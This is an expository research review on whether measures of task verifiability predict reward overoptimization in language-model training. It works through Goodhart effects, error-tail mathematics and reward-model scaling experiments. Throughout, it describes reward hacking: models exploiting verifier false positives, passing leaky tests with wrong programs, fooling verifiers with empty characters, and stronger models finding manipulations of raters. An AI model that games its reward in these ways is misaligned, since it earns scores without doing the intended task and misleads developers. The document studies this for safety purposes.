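# Whether measures of task verifiability predict reward overoptimization and training failure

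## What the indices measure and what they are asked to predict

A verifiability index is a number, measured before training, that expresses how checkable a task is. The three main candidates are how often independent judges give the same verdict on the same answers, how much a trusted check costs relative to producing the answer, and how long the true outcome takes to appear. Checkability matters because reinforcement learning, the method behind much of the recent progress in AI, needs a score for every answer a model produces. If nobody can check the answers well, developers have to train on a proxy for quality, and a model can learn to raise its proxy score without giving better answers. A task's index could plausibly predict where this will happen, but whether it does is an empirical question, and answering it requires a careful definition of the failure being predicted.

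### Two sources of reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, something scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For language models, the score, or reward, usually comes from either a learned reward model or a verifier.

The learned reward model is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains the usual pipeline to statisticians. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good answers that people wrote. They then show annotators two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. A second network, the reward model, learns to score each answer so that the difference between two scores predicts the annotators' choice. In the standard version, the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(A's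 score − B's score)), so a one-point lead means a 73 per cent chance. Finally, the developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, and annotators never see most of these answers.

A verifier is a program, test suite or model that accepts or rejects an answer during training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for the sum of the primes below 20. A short script extracts the final answer and returns 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the script runs unit tests. The model samples several answers to each question, and the algorithm makes the accepted ones more likely. Training then repeats the same questions, sometimes hundreds of times. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

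A verifier can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). Youden's J combines both kinds of error by subtracting the false-positive rate from the true-positive rate. A verifier that accepts 90 of 100 right answers and 20 of 100 wrong ones has a J of 0.7, and one that decides by coin toss has a J of 0. Errors are systematic if they depend on some property of the answer and random otherwise. A systematic false positive that the model can learn to trigger is an exploitable error.

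### When the score and the truth part ways

The proxy reward is the score that training optimizes, and the gold reward is whatever score an experimenter treats as the truth and compares the proxy against. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the expense of human labels by using one large reward model in place of human labelers. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimized against the smaller models, and tracked both scores. The gold score rose and then fell, along curves regular enough to fit with a formula, while the proxy score kept rising. Overoptimization is the later stage, when the proxy score rises and the gold score falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses much the same definition. Overfitting is a different problem, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new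 examples of the same task. An overoptimized model, as Lambert points out, really has improved at the proxy, but the proxy was the wrong target.

"Reward hacking" is a looser term. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) uses it for a kind of behaviour, taking shortcuts that meet a task's formal requirements but violate its intent. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) identifies it by a pattern in two scores, rising reward alongside falling performance. The behaviour can occur without the pattern, because a model can collect reward for some wrong answers while its overall performance stays flat or improves. It is clearer to use "reward hacking" for behaviour that earns proxy reward without doing the intended task, and "overoptimization" for the falling gold score.

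Researchers usually report the amount of optimization as the KL divergence, which measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point. It is the average, over the trained model's own answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. If a model starts out choosing evenly between two answers and training shifts it to 90/10, the divergence is 0.37. Developers often subtract a multiple of this number from the reward to keep the model from drifting toward answers that the reward model scores unreliably.

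Best-of-n sampling applies optimization pressure without training, by drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward. Its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 1.8 for 16 draws, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same effect, and they advise against using it to compare different methods. A forecast that a task breaks at a divergence of 10 therefore holds for at most one method of optimization.

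### The three indices in numbers

**Rater agreement** is how often independent judges of the same answers give the same verdict. Suppose two raters each judge 100 answers and accept 90. If 82 answers are accepted by both and 2 are rejected by both, raw agreement is 84 per cent. But two raters who each accepted 90 per cent of answers at random would agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the maximum possible beyond chance, which here gives (0.84 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.11. If each rater instead accepts 50 answers, with 42 accepted by both and 42 rejected by both, raw agreement is still 84 per cent, but chance agreement is 50 per cent and kappa is 0.68. Raw agreement therefore doesn't distinguish raters who share a standard from raters who agree mainly because they accept most answers.

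Published agreement rates are often not corrected for chance. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional work from 44 occupations, reports that expert graders agreed with one another 71 per cent of the time and that an automated grader agreed with the experts 66 per cent of the time. If the graders had only two verdicts and used them equally often, 71 per cent agreement would mean a kappa of 0.42.

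**The checking-cost ratio** is the cost of a trusted check of one answer divided by the cost of producing the answer. On the same benchmark's 220 public tasks, an expert took 109 minutes on average to review a model's work, worth 86 dollars at median wages, while a professional took 404 minutes to do the task from scratch, worth 361 dollars. The ratio is therefore 0.24 when a professional produces the answer. During training, though, the model produces the answers, and Patwardhan and colleagues put the cost of using GPT-5 at 1/474 of the human cost, or about 76 cents, which raises the ratio to roughly 113. The check is the same in both cases, so the ratio means little unless one knows whose production cost it uses, and it will keep rising as models get cheaper. A trusted check may also need more than one review, since experts agree only 71 per cent of the time and a single review is weak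 evidence. The benchmark's main results use three graders per sample, which at 86 dollars each comes to 258 dollars an answer.

**Resolution delay** is the time between an answer or action and the outcome that shows whether it was good. For example, a streaming service recommends a film on 1 March, and the subscriber clicks after five seconds and decides whether to renew on 31 March. If renewal shows that the recommendation was good, the delay is 30 days, and the five seconds are the delay for a proxy, the click. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) calls this delay "feedback latency" and gives examples ranging from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for a venture investment. Its model includes delay in the cost to verify, which equals the checker's wage times the delay, divided by the checker's experience, because the checker remains liable until the outcome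 arrives. That may be a fair way to price liability. For predicting what training will do, it is better to treat delay and cost separately, since an expensive expert review can be over in two hours, while a renewal record that costs almost nothing takes a month.

### Wei's law, and what it leaves out

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gave the general expectation its best-known form. Some tasks, he observes, are far easier to check than to do, such as a sudoku. Others take about as much work either way, such as adding two 900-digit numbers. A few are worse to check than to do: anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, and finding out whether it is good for people would take years. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and he adds that AI will solve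 every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The check tracks the quality of the solution as tightly as possible.
5. The check can rank solutions to a single problem, beyond passing or failing them.

Rater agreement roughly measures the first condition, and checking cost and delay cover the second and third. None of the three indices measures the fourth condition, which is the one most closely related to reward hacking.

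Wei's evidence is that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past decade meet the first four conditions and that AI has solved most of them. But he also says that a benchmark that failed those conditions would struggle to become popular. This makes his evidence much weaker, because popular benchmarks would then be checkable whether or not the law was true. He argues more persuasively that quick, clean checks allow many training steps with a lot of signal in each. In a passage reproduced by Willison (2025), Andrej Karpathy similarly argued that verifiability is the feature that best predicts what a neural network can learn to do well. He says the environment should let the model start over, make many attempts, and receive an automatic reward for each.

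Both are claims about how readily training works, and neither mentions reward hacking. The law does imply that hard-to-check tasks will train badly, but a model can train badly by simply learning little. If the reward were pure noise, the model would have nothing to exploit. For hacking to occur, the reward must err in favour of wrong answers, and it must favour the same kind of wrong answer each time. The model must also produce such answers often enough for training to reinforce them. For overoptimization, the habit must then grow until it does more harm than the honest learning does good. A low index might mean that the reward is more likely to err in favour of wrong answers, but it gives no information about the other conditions.

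Speed and scale can even worsen overoptimization, since a fast, scalable check lets developers apply far more optimization pressure to any flaw in it. Even in mathematics, where answers are among the easiest to check, *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that a verifier's accuracy in classifying answers does not necessarily reflect its resistance to hacking. Empty characters or garbled text easily fooled all the generative verifiers in that study, which are language models that write out a judgement. *The Verification Horizon*, a 2026 paper on rewards for coding agents, rates verification signals separately on scalability, faithfulness and robustness, and argues that achieving all three at once is the central challenge. Scalability corresponds to Wei's second and third conditions and faithfulness roughly to his fourth, but his list does not include robustness.

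Some writers state the stronger expectation outright. Catalini and colleagues argue that where checking costs more than anyone will pay, nothing stops an agent from exploiting the gap between the metric and what it is meant to measure. This is a prediction from an economic model, and the real cases of AI misconduct they cite in support do not compare cheaply checked tasks with expensive ones. Lambert writes that models are robust to over-optimization in mathematics and code, which is why most setups there use no learned reward model, and that many developers of reasoning models have also dropped the KL penalty. This practical testimony is useful, but the comparison changes the task and the type of reward together, so it cannot show which of them matters. The question is also unsettled for tasks that programs can check. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two accounts in the literature,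 one in which RLVR is robust to false positives and any hacking comes from the model it started with, and another in which training amplifies the hacking.

### Predicting what, exactly

An index might predict whether a planned training run will fail at all. This is the hardest prediction because it requires a threshold that holds across models and training methods. Predicting which tasks in a set will go wrong first is easier because it requires only the right order. For a developer deciding when to stop, it is more useful to predict how early the gold score will peak. An index might also predict the severity of a failure, which can take at least three forms: slowed learning, in which the model reaches the same end point later; a plateau, in which it settles at a lower one; and a collapse, in which it loses ability that it had.

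Exposure, meaning how much wrong behaviour gets rewarded, should also be separated from damage, meaning how much true performance is lost as a result. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, provides the clearest case of exposure with little sign of damage. Before training models on programming problems, Zhang sampled solutions from the untrained model and counted those that passed the problem's own tests but failed a much larger set. This audit predicted well which problems would later reward wrong programs. Yet models trained on the leaky tests finished only 0.20 percentage points behind models trained on the stricter ones, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points on the gap. Zhang describes the audit as locating "exposure, not final damage". The models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, so larger models or longer runs could give different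 results.

Measuring the damage from a flawed reward requires a control run that is identical except for being trained on a better reward. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) had such a control, trained on an exact reward, and its main flawed verifier led to lower true performance than the control in every replication run. A study that only counts rewarded mistakes cannot show whether those mistakes reduced true performance.

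### What would count as success

The reasonable test for an index is whether it ranks tasks correctly, which a rank correlation measures. A correlation of 1 means the index puts the tasks in exactly the order in which they later fail, and 0 means no relation. Zhang's audit reached a rank correlation of 0.80 with exposure.

Judging an index only by how well it ranks tasks is too lenient, because difficulty alone can produce a good ranking. If a verifier accepts 10 per cent of wrong answers on every task, 2 per cent of all answers earn undeserved reward on an easy task where the model is wrong 20 per cent of the time, and 8 per cent do on a hard task where it is wrong 80 per cent of the time. The verifier is equally good on both tasks, but any index that rises with difficulty will appear to predict the difference. The three indices may well rise with difficulty, since models in the GDPval results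 did worse on tasks that took professionals longer, and longer tasks presumably take longer to review. An index therefore has to rank tasks better than difficulty does. Zhang's correlation passes that test, falling only to 0.79 after a control for difficulty, but it comes from an audit that counts a verifier's actual errors, which is not one of the three indices.

Difficulty is also a rival predictor, and it is cheaper to measure than rater agreement, which costs 86 dollars per verdict on work like GDPval's. Before a run, many teams already sample perhaps 16 answers to each problem to measure its difficulty and, as Lambert describes, keep the problems that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 per cent of the time.

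## What theory says each index can capture

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It covers several different failures, and an index that predicts one may not predict another. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. For the regressional effect, rater agreement gives an exact theoretical forecast of how much of an apparent gain is real. That forecast does not cover a fall in gold reward, which never happens in the simplest model.

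### Four ways a proxy fails under selection

The regressional effect is that selecting for a high proxy score also selects for chance error that raises the score. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the post in which Garrabrant first set out the four effects, notes that height helps in basketball, but that the best player is only 6 feet 3 and a random seven-footer would probably be worse.

The extremal effect appears when very high scores come from conditions in which the relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. In an example from Gao and colleagues, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher at any length. Training a language model against it then produces answers that are far too long.

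In the causal effect, someone raises the proxy without advancing the goal. For example, a teacher can raise test scores by altering them, without students learning anything. The adversarial effect requires a second agent with its own goals. In a possibly untrue story from colonial India, the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect it, and the country ended up with more cobras than before.

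### What rater correlation predicts when errors are random

Let X be the gold reward of an answer and Z the error in its score, so that the proxy is X + Z. Suppose that X and Z are independent and normal, each with an average of zero. The best prediction of X from the proxy is then a straight line through zero, and its slope is the covariance of X with the proxy divided by the variance of the proxy. Since the error is independent of quality, that covariance is simply Var(X), and the variance of the proxy is Var(X) + Var(Z). An answer with proxy score p therefore has

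expected gold reward = p × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

Gao and colleagues prove that gold reward rises linearly with the proxy when the error is normal, and approximately linearly when the error is small and bounded. The slope is between 0 and 1, so gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls.

Suppose two raters score the same answers, and each score is X plus an independent error with variance Var(Z). The covariance of their scores is then Var(X). Each rater's scores have variance Var(X) + Var(Z), so the correlation between them is Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)), which equals the slope. Developers can therefore estimate the slope from two sets of ratings without observing the gold reward.

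A correlation of 0.5 means that quality and error have equal variance, so half of the apparent gain from picking the best-scoring answer is real, however many answers one picks from. If quality and error each have a variance of 1, the best-scoring of 16 answers beats the average by about 2.5 points on the proxy, of which 1.25 are real. With 1,000 answers, the gain is about 4.6 points, of which 2.3 are real.

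Averaging several raters makes the slope steeper, because the average of k independent raters has error variance Var(Z)/k. If two single raters correlate at r, the slope for the average is kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). When r is 0.5, the slope is 0.67 with two raters, 0.8 with four and 0.9 with nine. GDPval's figures imply a cost of 86 dollars per review, so nine reviews would cost 774 dollars per answer.

For pass/fail verdicts, agreement between raters is similarly linked to their accuracy. If raters err independently and have the same error rates, kappa equals J² × p(1 − p)/(q(1 − q)), where J is Youden's J, p is the share of answers that are right, and q is the share that each rater accepts. When half the answers are right, two raters who each accept 90 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones (so J is 0.7) have a kappa of 0.49.

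*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) provides the best evidence for this kind of forecast. Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time, picked the version that scored best on a small set of questions, and measured its real advantage over the other versions on different questions. Across nine settings, the normal formula predicted the ratio of real to measured advantage with an average error of 0.064, though it was too optimistic where the true effects had heavy tails. With 16 questions, only 1 to 51 per cent of the winner's measured advantage was real. A system could estimate the ratio from its own scores, and discounting by that estimate brought the winners' average advantage within 0.6 points of the truth, compared with 5.0 points before. But the measurement error in these tests came from the random choice of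 questions, so by design it was close to the formula's assumptions, and raters' errors may not be.

The correlation given by the formula also depends on which answers are rated. As training makes answers more uniformly good, Var(X) shrinks, but the raters' error may not. If Var(X) falls from 1 to 0.25 while the error variance stays at 1, the correlation drops from 0.5 to 0.2. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove a related result for normal variables in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*. As the proxy threshold rises, the correlation between proxy and goal among the answers above it falls toward zero, while the goal keeps improving. They call this case benign. A drop in agreement midway through training is therefore weak evidence that anything has gone wrong.

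Random error can lower gold reward in one situation, when a system repeatedly replaces what it already has and most of the proposed changes are harmful. Suppose a change lowers gold reward by one point and the measurement error has a standard deviation of one point. The change will look like an improvement 16 per cent of the time. If the system keeps every apparent improvement, its gold reward gradually falls even though each change it accepted was measured as a gain. In Hu and Tang's experiments most rewrites after the first were harmful, but the decline appeared in their exploratory runs and not in the pre-registered ones.

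### Heavy-tailed error

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. With normal error, a huge error is so improbable that a very high score usually reflects some real quality and some luck. With heavy-tailed error, a very high score most likely comes from a single enormous error. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected quality of answers above a proxy threshold approaches the average for all answers as the threshold rises. The post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* works through an example of overoptimization with unbiased raters, in which quality improves under light selection and then falls back as selection strengthens.

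A KL penalty doesn't rule out reward overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues prove that under heavy-tailed error, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model and giving answers no better than before, though training may not find these policies.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) analyze in *Whether or Where?* what happens to best-of-n sampling when gold reward has a ceiling and a floor. With normal error, gold reward keeps rising toward the ceiling. With Laplace error, whose tails are exactly exponential, it levels off. With heavy-tailed error, it eventually returns to the average. In simulations of up to 512 draws, gold reward fell at all six correlations tested for each of the four heaviest-tailed kinds of error, and a higher correlation only delayed the fall and made it smaller. In this model, the tail of the error determines whether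 gold reward peaks, and correlation affects how many draws it takes to reach the peak.

Rater agreement contains very little information about the upper tail of scores. In best-of-n selection with n = 64, the selected answer comes from the top 1 per cent of scores nearly half the time, and a fault confined to the top 1 in 10,000 answers has little effect until n approaches 10,000. Raters who have judged a few hundred ordinary answers will have seen almost no answers from that tail.

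It is less clear how often real reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found their scores consistent with light tails, which suggests light-tailed errors but doesn't prove them. Gui and colleagues found that tail failures were rare in a public dataset of 65 task and reward model pairings, and occurred only in code generation. Bounded scores, such as pass/fail verdicts, also rule out the unbounded errors that the theorem needs. Heavy tails alone probably don't explain most overoptimization.

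### Error that depends on quality

Dependence between error and quality is the more likely cause. If the two are independent, selecting for a high proxy score can't lower expected quality below that of a random answer, whatever the shape of the tails.

Kwa and colleagues have an example in which the raters are unbiased at every level of quality. Quality has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Raters judge very good and very bad answers perfectly, but on answers within one standard deviation of the average they make normal errors with a variance of 4. Two such raters, erring independently, would correlate at 0.27. The regressional formula then predicts that an answer scoring 4 has an expected quality of about 1.1, when in fact it is 0.29. At that score, a middling answer with a generous error is about 150 times more common than an excellent answer judged correctly. Expected quality peaks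 at 0.91, for scores near 1.75, and then falls. (Kwa and colleagues say that it tends to 0 under unlimited selection. The limit is actually 1, since even among middling answers the highest scores favour the better ones, but quality only approaches it at scores far too rare to matter.)

The shape of the error can matter more than its size. Gui and colleagues prove that if normal error is largest for the worst answers, enough selection drives best-of-n below random choice. In one simulated case where gold reward fell, the proxy still had a rank accuracy of 0.83. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse tasks where answers are simply right or wrong. They let right answers score higher on average and wrong ones vary more. The best wrong answer then catches up with the best right one at roughly

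n = exp(gap in averages² / (2 × gap in standard deviations²)).

If right answers score 1 higher than wrong ones on average, with a standard deviation of 1, the crossover depends heavily on the spread of wrong answers. It comes at about 7 draws when their standard deviation is 1.5, and at about 3,000 when it is 1.25. But the proxy scores a right answer above a wrong one 71 per cent of the time in the first case and 73 per cent in the second, so an index based on ordinary comparisons would rate the two tasks as almost equally safe.

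Dependence between error and quality can reverse the slope. Majka and El-Mhamdi extend the formula to normal errors whose covariance with quality is C, and the slope becomes (Var(X) + C)/(Var(X) + Var(Z) + 2C). They assume that quality varies more than error, which keeps the slope positive. Without that assumption, a quality variance of 1, an error variance of 4 and a covariance of −1.5 give a slope of −0.25, so higher-scoring answers are worse on average. Agreement between raters doesn't show the slope's sign, because kappa depends on J squared. In the pass/fail example, two raters who accept 20 per cent of right answers and 90 per cent of wrong ones have the same kappa, 0.49, as two who give the opposite verdicts.

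Measuring the tail of the error would not be enough to predict whether over-optimizing a measure is merely useless or actually harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome depends on the tail, but they assumed that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a dependent case in which large errors go with poor answers. In that case, optimization drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail.

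### Answers outside the range the raters saw

The formula also assumes that the relation measured on ordinary answers continues to hold at the extremes. A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has only three possible answers:

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True acceptability | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
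| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Over the model's ordinary output, proxy and acceptability correlate at 0.88. A single draw has an expected acceptability of 0.74. Best-of-4 raises this to 0.84, because it usually selects A. Best-of-100 lowers it to 0.47, because 100 draws usually include C, which has the highest proxy score. A rater who checked 50 ordinary answers would have a 36 per cent chance of never seeing C.

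*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional effect to interpolation and the extremal effect to extrapolation, and says the extremal effect is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up. A good initial correlation between proxy and true reward gives little protection against reward hacking. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found reward hacking in simulated environments even though the two rewards were positively correlated in three of the four tested. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as occurring when a proxy correlates with the true reward under the starting policy, but optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than that policy achieved.

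### Which index bears on which effect

| Effect | Relevant index | Proved | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Rater agreement | Correlation equals the slope when errors are normal and independent of quality and of each other | Real raters' errors are close enough to this |
| Extremal | Checking cost and delay, indirectly | Qualities left out of evaluation get too little effort | Costlier or slower tasks leave out more of what matters |
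| Causal | Delay, loosely | Nothing specific to delay | Early signals offer more ways around the outcome |
| Adversarial | None | None | None |

The argument for checking cost as an index starts from the qualities that an evaluation doesn't cover. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model an AI system that divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities, only some of which are evaluated. They prove that the uncovered qualities get less effort than is ideal. For example, if two qualities are equally valuable and each grows with the square root of effort, the ideal split is 50/50. If only one is covered, and the evaluation and the true objective influence behaviour equally, the split becomes 80/20 and total value is 5 per cent below the ideal. The theorem doesn't predict that gold reward will fall, because it compares the model with an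 ideal allocation of the same effort, and a model could fall short of that ideal while improving throughout training.

Each additional quality costs some minimum amount to evaluate, so a budget limits how many qualities an evaluation can cover. Wang and Huang argue that this problem grows quickly for AI agents because every pair of tools can interact. If all pairs do, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities to check, and 100 tools create at least 5,050. A budget that covers one quality per tool would cover at most 18 per cent of them with 10 tools and 2 per cent with 100.

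This supports a link with the absolute cost of checking more than with the checking-cost ratio, because the ratio can rise without changing how much the evaluation covers. The ratio becomes informative if developers set their checking budget in proportion to their spending on generating answers. At GDPval's ratio of about 113, a developer who spent equally on both could afford a trusted review of about one answer in 113.

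Wang and Huang also define a "distortion index" that developers could compute before deployment from the reward's sensitivity to each quality. It can rank the qualities an evaluation covers, but it gives every uncovered quality the same value, so it can't predict which of those will degrade most. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) hypothesize more broadly that compressing a many-sided goal into one score gives different behaviours the same reward. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated one might score equally.

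The case for delay is more informal. A proxy measured before the outcome misses whatever happens in between. Relying on it may also lead to the causal effect, as when a misleading film poster raises clicks without making anyone more likely to renew a subscription. But the length of the delay doesn't measure how much the proxy misses. Clicks could predict renewals almost perfectly at one streaming service and hardly at all at another, even if both wait 30 days for renewals.

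None of the indices measures the adversarial effect, because that effect depends on the model being trained as well as on the task. A stronger model facing the same raters, costs and delays may find manipulations that a weaker one can't. Agreement among raters might even rise if a persuasive wrong answer convinces them all. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to use adversarial strategies, and warned that their scaling laws might stop holding once models could use them.

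Still, an index can rank tasks by risk without measuring a mechanism. Tasks on which experts disagree, reviews are expensive and results come late may also tend to have the poorest proxies. If errors have similar tails across tasks, a higher correlation should also mean a later peak, so agreement could rank tasks correctly. Gui and colleagues provide some support for this. They built a statistic to detect trouble among the top-scoring answers, but ordinary rank accuracy predicted where limiting the number of draws would help about as well as their statistic did. However, they measured rank accuracy against known correct answers, whereas agreement between raters is measured without them.

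The formula also fits reinforcement learning from human feedback imperfectly, because it describes selection by the raters' own scores, with fresh error on every answer. That method uses a reward model instead, and its error on a given answer is the same every time, so a model in training can learn to exploit it even if the raters' mistakes were random. Even if raters agreed perfectly and were right about every answer they judged, the reward model would still be wrong about some answers they hadn't judged.

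## Reward-model experiments with noise-free labels

Gao and colleagues found overoptimization even when a single model supplied all the labels, so that no label contradicted another. Disagreement between raters may still make overoptimization worse, but overoptimization can occur without it. The point at which gold reward peaked also depended on the size of the reward model and the amount of training data, both of which a developer can change without changing the task.

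### How the experiment works

Later studies have copied the design, which has five steps:

1. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models on human-written answers to a broad range of instructions.
2. A fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt. The gold model, a reward model with 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT work, scored both, and the answer with the higher score always counted as the preferred one. This produced 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which the researchers kept for testing.
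3. They trained proxy reward models on the other 90,000 comparisons, in sizes from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimized a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm.
5. They scored the resulting answers with the gold model, on a scale where the starting model averages 0 and the standard deviation is 1.

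They had also tried drawing the labels at random according to the gold scores, but the results were noisier.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the one ranked highest by a proxy with 12 million parameters was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Of 100 answers, the one it ranked highest was a sentence about a tornado, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34.

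### Where gold reward peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. Averaged over many prompts, gold reward R followed one of two formulas:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β are fitted to each curve. Roughly, α is the rate at which optimization improves performance early on, and β is how strongly further optimization reduces that improvement. The second formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails very close to that point.

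Gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β and its height is α²/4β. (A figure caption in the paper mistakenly gives the distance, α/2β, as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is β times that distance.

The coefficients in this example are invented:

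| Method | α | β | d at peak | KL divergence at peak | Gold reward at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.20 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 1.25 |
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.18 | 2.8 | 7.7 | 1.39 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.40 | 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.36 | 5.9 | 35 | 2.13 |

In the first row, the peak comes at about 1,400 draws. By 60,000 draws, gold reward has slipped from 1.25 to 1.16.

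The table also shows that the peak would be hard to forecast. Lowering β by 10 per cent moves the best-of-n peak from a divergence of 6.3 to 7.7, but the reinforcement learning peak from 20 to 35, because β appears inside an exponential. An index that predicted β to within 10 per cent would be remarkably good, yet it could still misplace the peak badly. The error might reduce gold reward only slightly, though, because the curve is flat near the top. If β is really 0.40 and a developer keeps training to a divergence of 35, gold reward falls only from 1.79 to 1.71.

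Gao and colleagues made one successful forecast. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000. But the forecast extended a curve they had already partly measured using gold scores for optimized answers, and a verifiability index would have to predict overoptimization without those scores.

### What moves the peak

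**Proxy size.** With a 1.2-billion-parameter language model and all 90,000 comparisons, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly with the logarithm of its size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every size. A larger proxy therefore gave a later and higher peak, and the trend was regular enough to predict the peak for one size from the others.

**Data size.** More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, though α and β changed less regularly than they did with proxy size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693 on held-out pairs. Extra passes over the same data made little difference. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 comparisons gave 0.655. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* has since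 proposed a formula for how the peak grows with the number of comparisons. The cost of checking could matter because it limits how many comparisons a developer can buy. At GDPval's $86 per review, with one review per comparison, 2,000 comparisons would cost $172,000 and 90,000 would cost $7.7 million.

**Policy size.** The policy is the language model trained on the proxy's scores. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The researchers had expected the larger policy to overoptimize sooner. They tested only these two sizes.

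Adding a penalty for KL divergence to the reward had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. At any given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not improve the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

All these runs used the same kinds of prompts and the same rater, and every label cost the same and arrived immediately. Each of the three indices therefore has a single value for the whole experiment, yet the peak occurs at different divergences in different runs. An index measured on the task alone can't specify the divergence at which training will go wrong. It might still rank tasks correctly for a developer who uses the same reward-model size and number of comparisons for each task.

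### What α and β might mean

Two copies of the gold model would give identical scores, so their correlation would be 1. With this correlation, the regressional formula would wrongly predict that all of the apparent gain is real, because the correlation doesn't account for the proxy's own errors.

Gao and colleagues attribute α mainly to the regressional effect. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, so they read the difference between its slope and α as the share of optimization that goes into selecting for the proxy's errors. They attribute β mostly to the extremal effect, in which optimized answers move away from those in the proxy's training data. This would explain why β shrinks as proxies get larger and, presumably, more robust. In a post about the paper, they call these links "initial correspondences". That caution seems right, because no experiment separated the two effects.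 Gold reward could also fall among answers similar to the training data if the proxy's errors depend on answer quality. The best-of-n results make this a serious possibility, because best-of-n only picks from answers the starting model already gives.

### Training without a separate reward model

Overoptimization can also happen without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), train the language model directly on the comparisons. They raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model.

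Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, using three direct alignment algorithms. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset, and its verdicts served as the gold reward. As KL divergence grew, the models' win rate rose and then fell. Many runs with a loose KL constraint did best after a quarter of the data, then got worse. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these curves well, but so did a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, so the data don't show which formula is right.

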